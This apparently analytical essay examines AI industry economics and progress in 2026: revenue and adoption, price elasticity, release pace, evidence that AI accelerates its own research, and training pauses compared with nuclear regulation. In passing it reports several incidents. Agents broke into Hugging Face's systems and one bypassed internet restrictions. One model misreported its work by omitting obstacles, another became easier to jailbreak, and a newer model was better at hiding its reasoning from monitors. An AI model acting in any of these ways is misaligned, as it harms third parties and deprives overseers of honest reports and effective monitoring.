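Adoption has grown far more slowly than revenue. In the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses, the share using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. Revenue also comes from individuals and other countries, which the survey doesn't cover, but the gap suggests that much of the revenue growth came from existing customers spending more, as happened when computing moved into data centres and sales of personal computers stopped growing.

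OpenAI's own staff are an extreme example. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, 62 per cent more than in September, and one in ten used at least $23,000 worth. At the October rate, the median researcher would use about $600,000 worth in a working year. The median researcher said they would give up 30 per cent of their team's computing power, or 40 per cent of its staff, to keep the agents for three months. However, these researchers do not pay for the agents, and they work for the company that sells them.

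A rough price elasticity follows from figures given earlier. If the price of a given ability falls 5- to 10-fold a year while revenue triples, the elasticity is

1 + ln 3 ÷ ln 5 = 1.7, or 1 + ln 3 ÷ ln 10 = 1.5.

This estimate is in the range found for computers, but it is probably too high because it assumes that lower prices caused the whole rise in revenue. Newer models can also do things that no earlier model could do at any price. A better test would be to watch sales when the price of one model changes. OpenAI charges 20 per cent less per token for GPT-6.2 Astra than for GPT-6 Astra, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). With an elasticity of 1.5, that cut alone should raise revenue by about 12 per cent.

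Investors react to the ability charts as well as sales. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* compares METR's chart with Moore's law and reports that companies compete for the longest time horizon and spend heavily, hoping to continue the curve. Moore's forecast also became an industry target, but chipmakers could check it by counting the components on a chip.

### Fast replacement, but few separate parts

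GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year from March 2023, and no model since has led for as long, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. That gap of less than eleven weeks is shorter than the time it takes to manufacture a chip.

Customers can often switch to a new model without rebuilding the software around it, so AI is modular from the outside. Inside, training adjusts billions of numbers together, and improving one ability can damage another. According to OpenAI's safety report, as covered in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing its work. OpenAI also found that the model had become easier to trick into answering dangerous requests, and adjusted it before release. In McNerney's terms, this looks like high design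 complexity, which should slow progress. But progress has stayed rapid, perhaps because developers can run so many experiments.

### Is AI speeding up its own improvement?

Computing always had a feedback loop, since engineers used computers to design better chips. AI's loop could be stronger because the models write code and run experiments. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises the best evidence, which METR reported on 5 November after its researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic. METR found that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI use and was confident that faster growth in computation had not caused it.

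Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful, saying it would help competitors, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. METR also warned that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow and that its measure covers tasks that are easy to check. Employees' guesses that AI made them up to 12 times as fast were weak evidence, because they had answered casually and because speeding up employees does not speed up a company by the same amount.

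*dprkay's Shortform* (2026) instead fits the chart's data with a single jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to higher spending and other inputs, and adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. The Russtechnology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI puts the ECI trend since August 2025 at 16.4 points a year, only about a sixth faster than Epoch's 14. The best models as a group had therefore not doubled their pace, whatever happened inside Anthropic.

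A controlled trial avoids some of these problems. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned researchers to an older or a newer Anthropic model and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those using the newer model, Claude Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with Claude Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The trial was a pilot with a single task of the kind that AI does well.

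Even a large speed-up may not sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues define a *self-sustaining acceleration* as one that continues without any growth in outside inputs such as researchers or computation. They track the percentage change in the rate at which algorithms improve when the existing algorithms become 1 per cent better. The effect has two parts:

total effect = direct effect + (effect of AI ability on research × effect of algorithms on AI ability).

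The direct effect is usually well below 1, because new ideas become harder to find, as they did in chip research. Progress accelerates by itself only if the total exceeds 1.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate that each extra point on the ECI would have to make research at least 15 per cent more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain per point since coding agents arrived is 9 per cent, and rising. At 14 points a year, a gain of 9 per cent a point makes research about 3.3 times as productive each year, while 15 per cent would make it seven times as productive. The 9 per cent estimate relies on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, which METR treated as weak evidence in Anthropic's case. Shortages of computation for experiments, or of human judgement, could also weaken the loop as it grows. Forecasters can therefore expect AI to help sustain the present pace, but they have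 little basis yet for forecasting an explosion.

### Safety pauses and the comparison with reactors

Nuclear power could produce electricity well before the public and regulators decided how much safety they wanted, and stricter rules then interrupted plants under construction. AI developers faced a milder version of this problem in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. In September it paused more training after an agent bypassed its internet restrictions, and the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

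So far the pauses have been short. GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale seven weeks after the report that its predecessor had been shelved. The ECI rises about 14 points a year, so a seven-week delay amounts to about two points, too little to see in the trend. By contrast, the average construction time of French reactors rose by more than five years between the first series and the last. A company that pauses alone also loses customers to its rivals, and a software fault is usually quicker to fix than a fault in a reactor.

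But pressure for longer pauses is growing as the models become more capable. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that it rates "High" for AI self-improvement, and the company applied its strongest safeguards yet. The time OpenAI's researchers spent on safety and alignment (making models behave as intended) rose by 77 per cent between January and September. Mowshowitz reports that in some tests the new model was better than GPT-6 Astra at hiding its reasoning from monitors, which would make later safety checks harder.

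Public trust is also weak where outsiders cannot check the evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that METR's access depends on company policy, though states, the White House and Congress are working on rules for independent audits. It also quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who sees a reasonable chance that a disaster will kill very large numbers of people within six months. The article calls that timing an outlier, even among people who worry about AI. In Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Christiano calls for a pause until safety and security are much better.

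A pause covering every leading developer would need a measure of progress they all accepted. OpenAI has published its record on one candidate, *perplexity*, and suggested using it to set the pace, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. It is much closer to a physical quantity than a benchmark score is, but nobody can yet tell which new abilities a given fall in perplexity will bring. Nuclear power regulators could at least measure the heat and radiation they wanted to limit.
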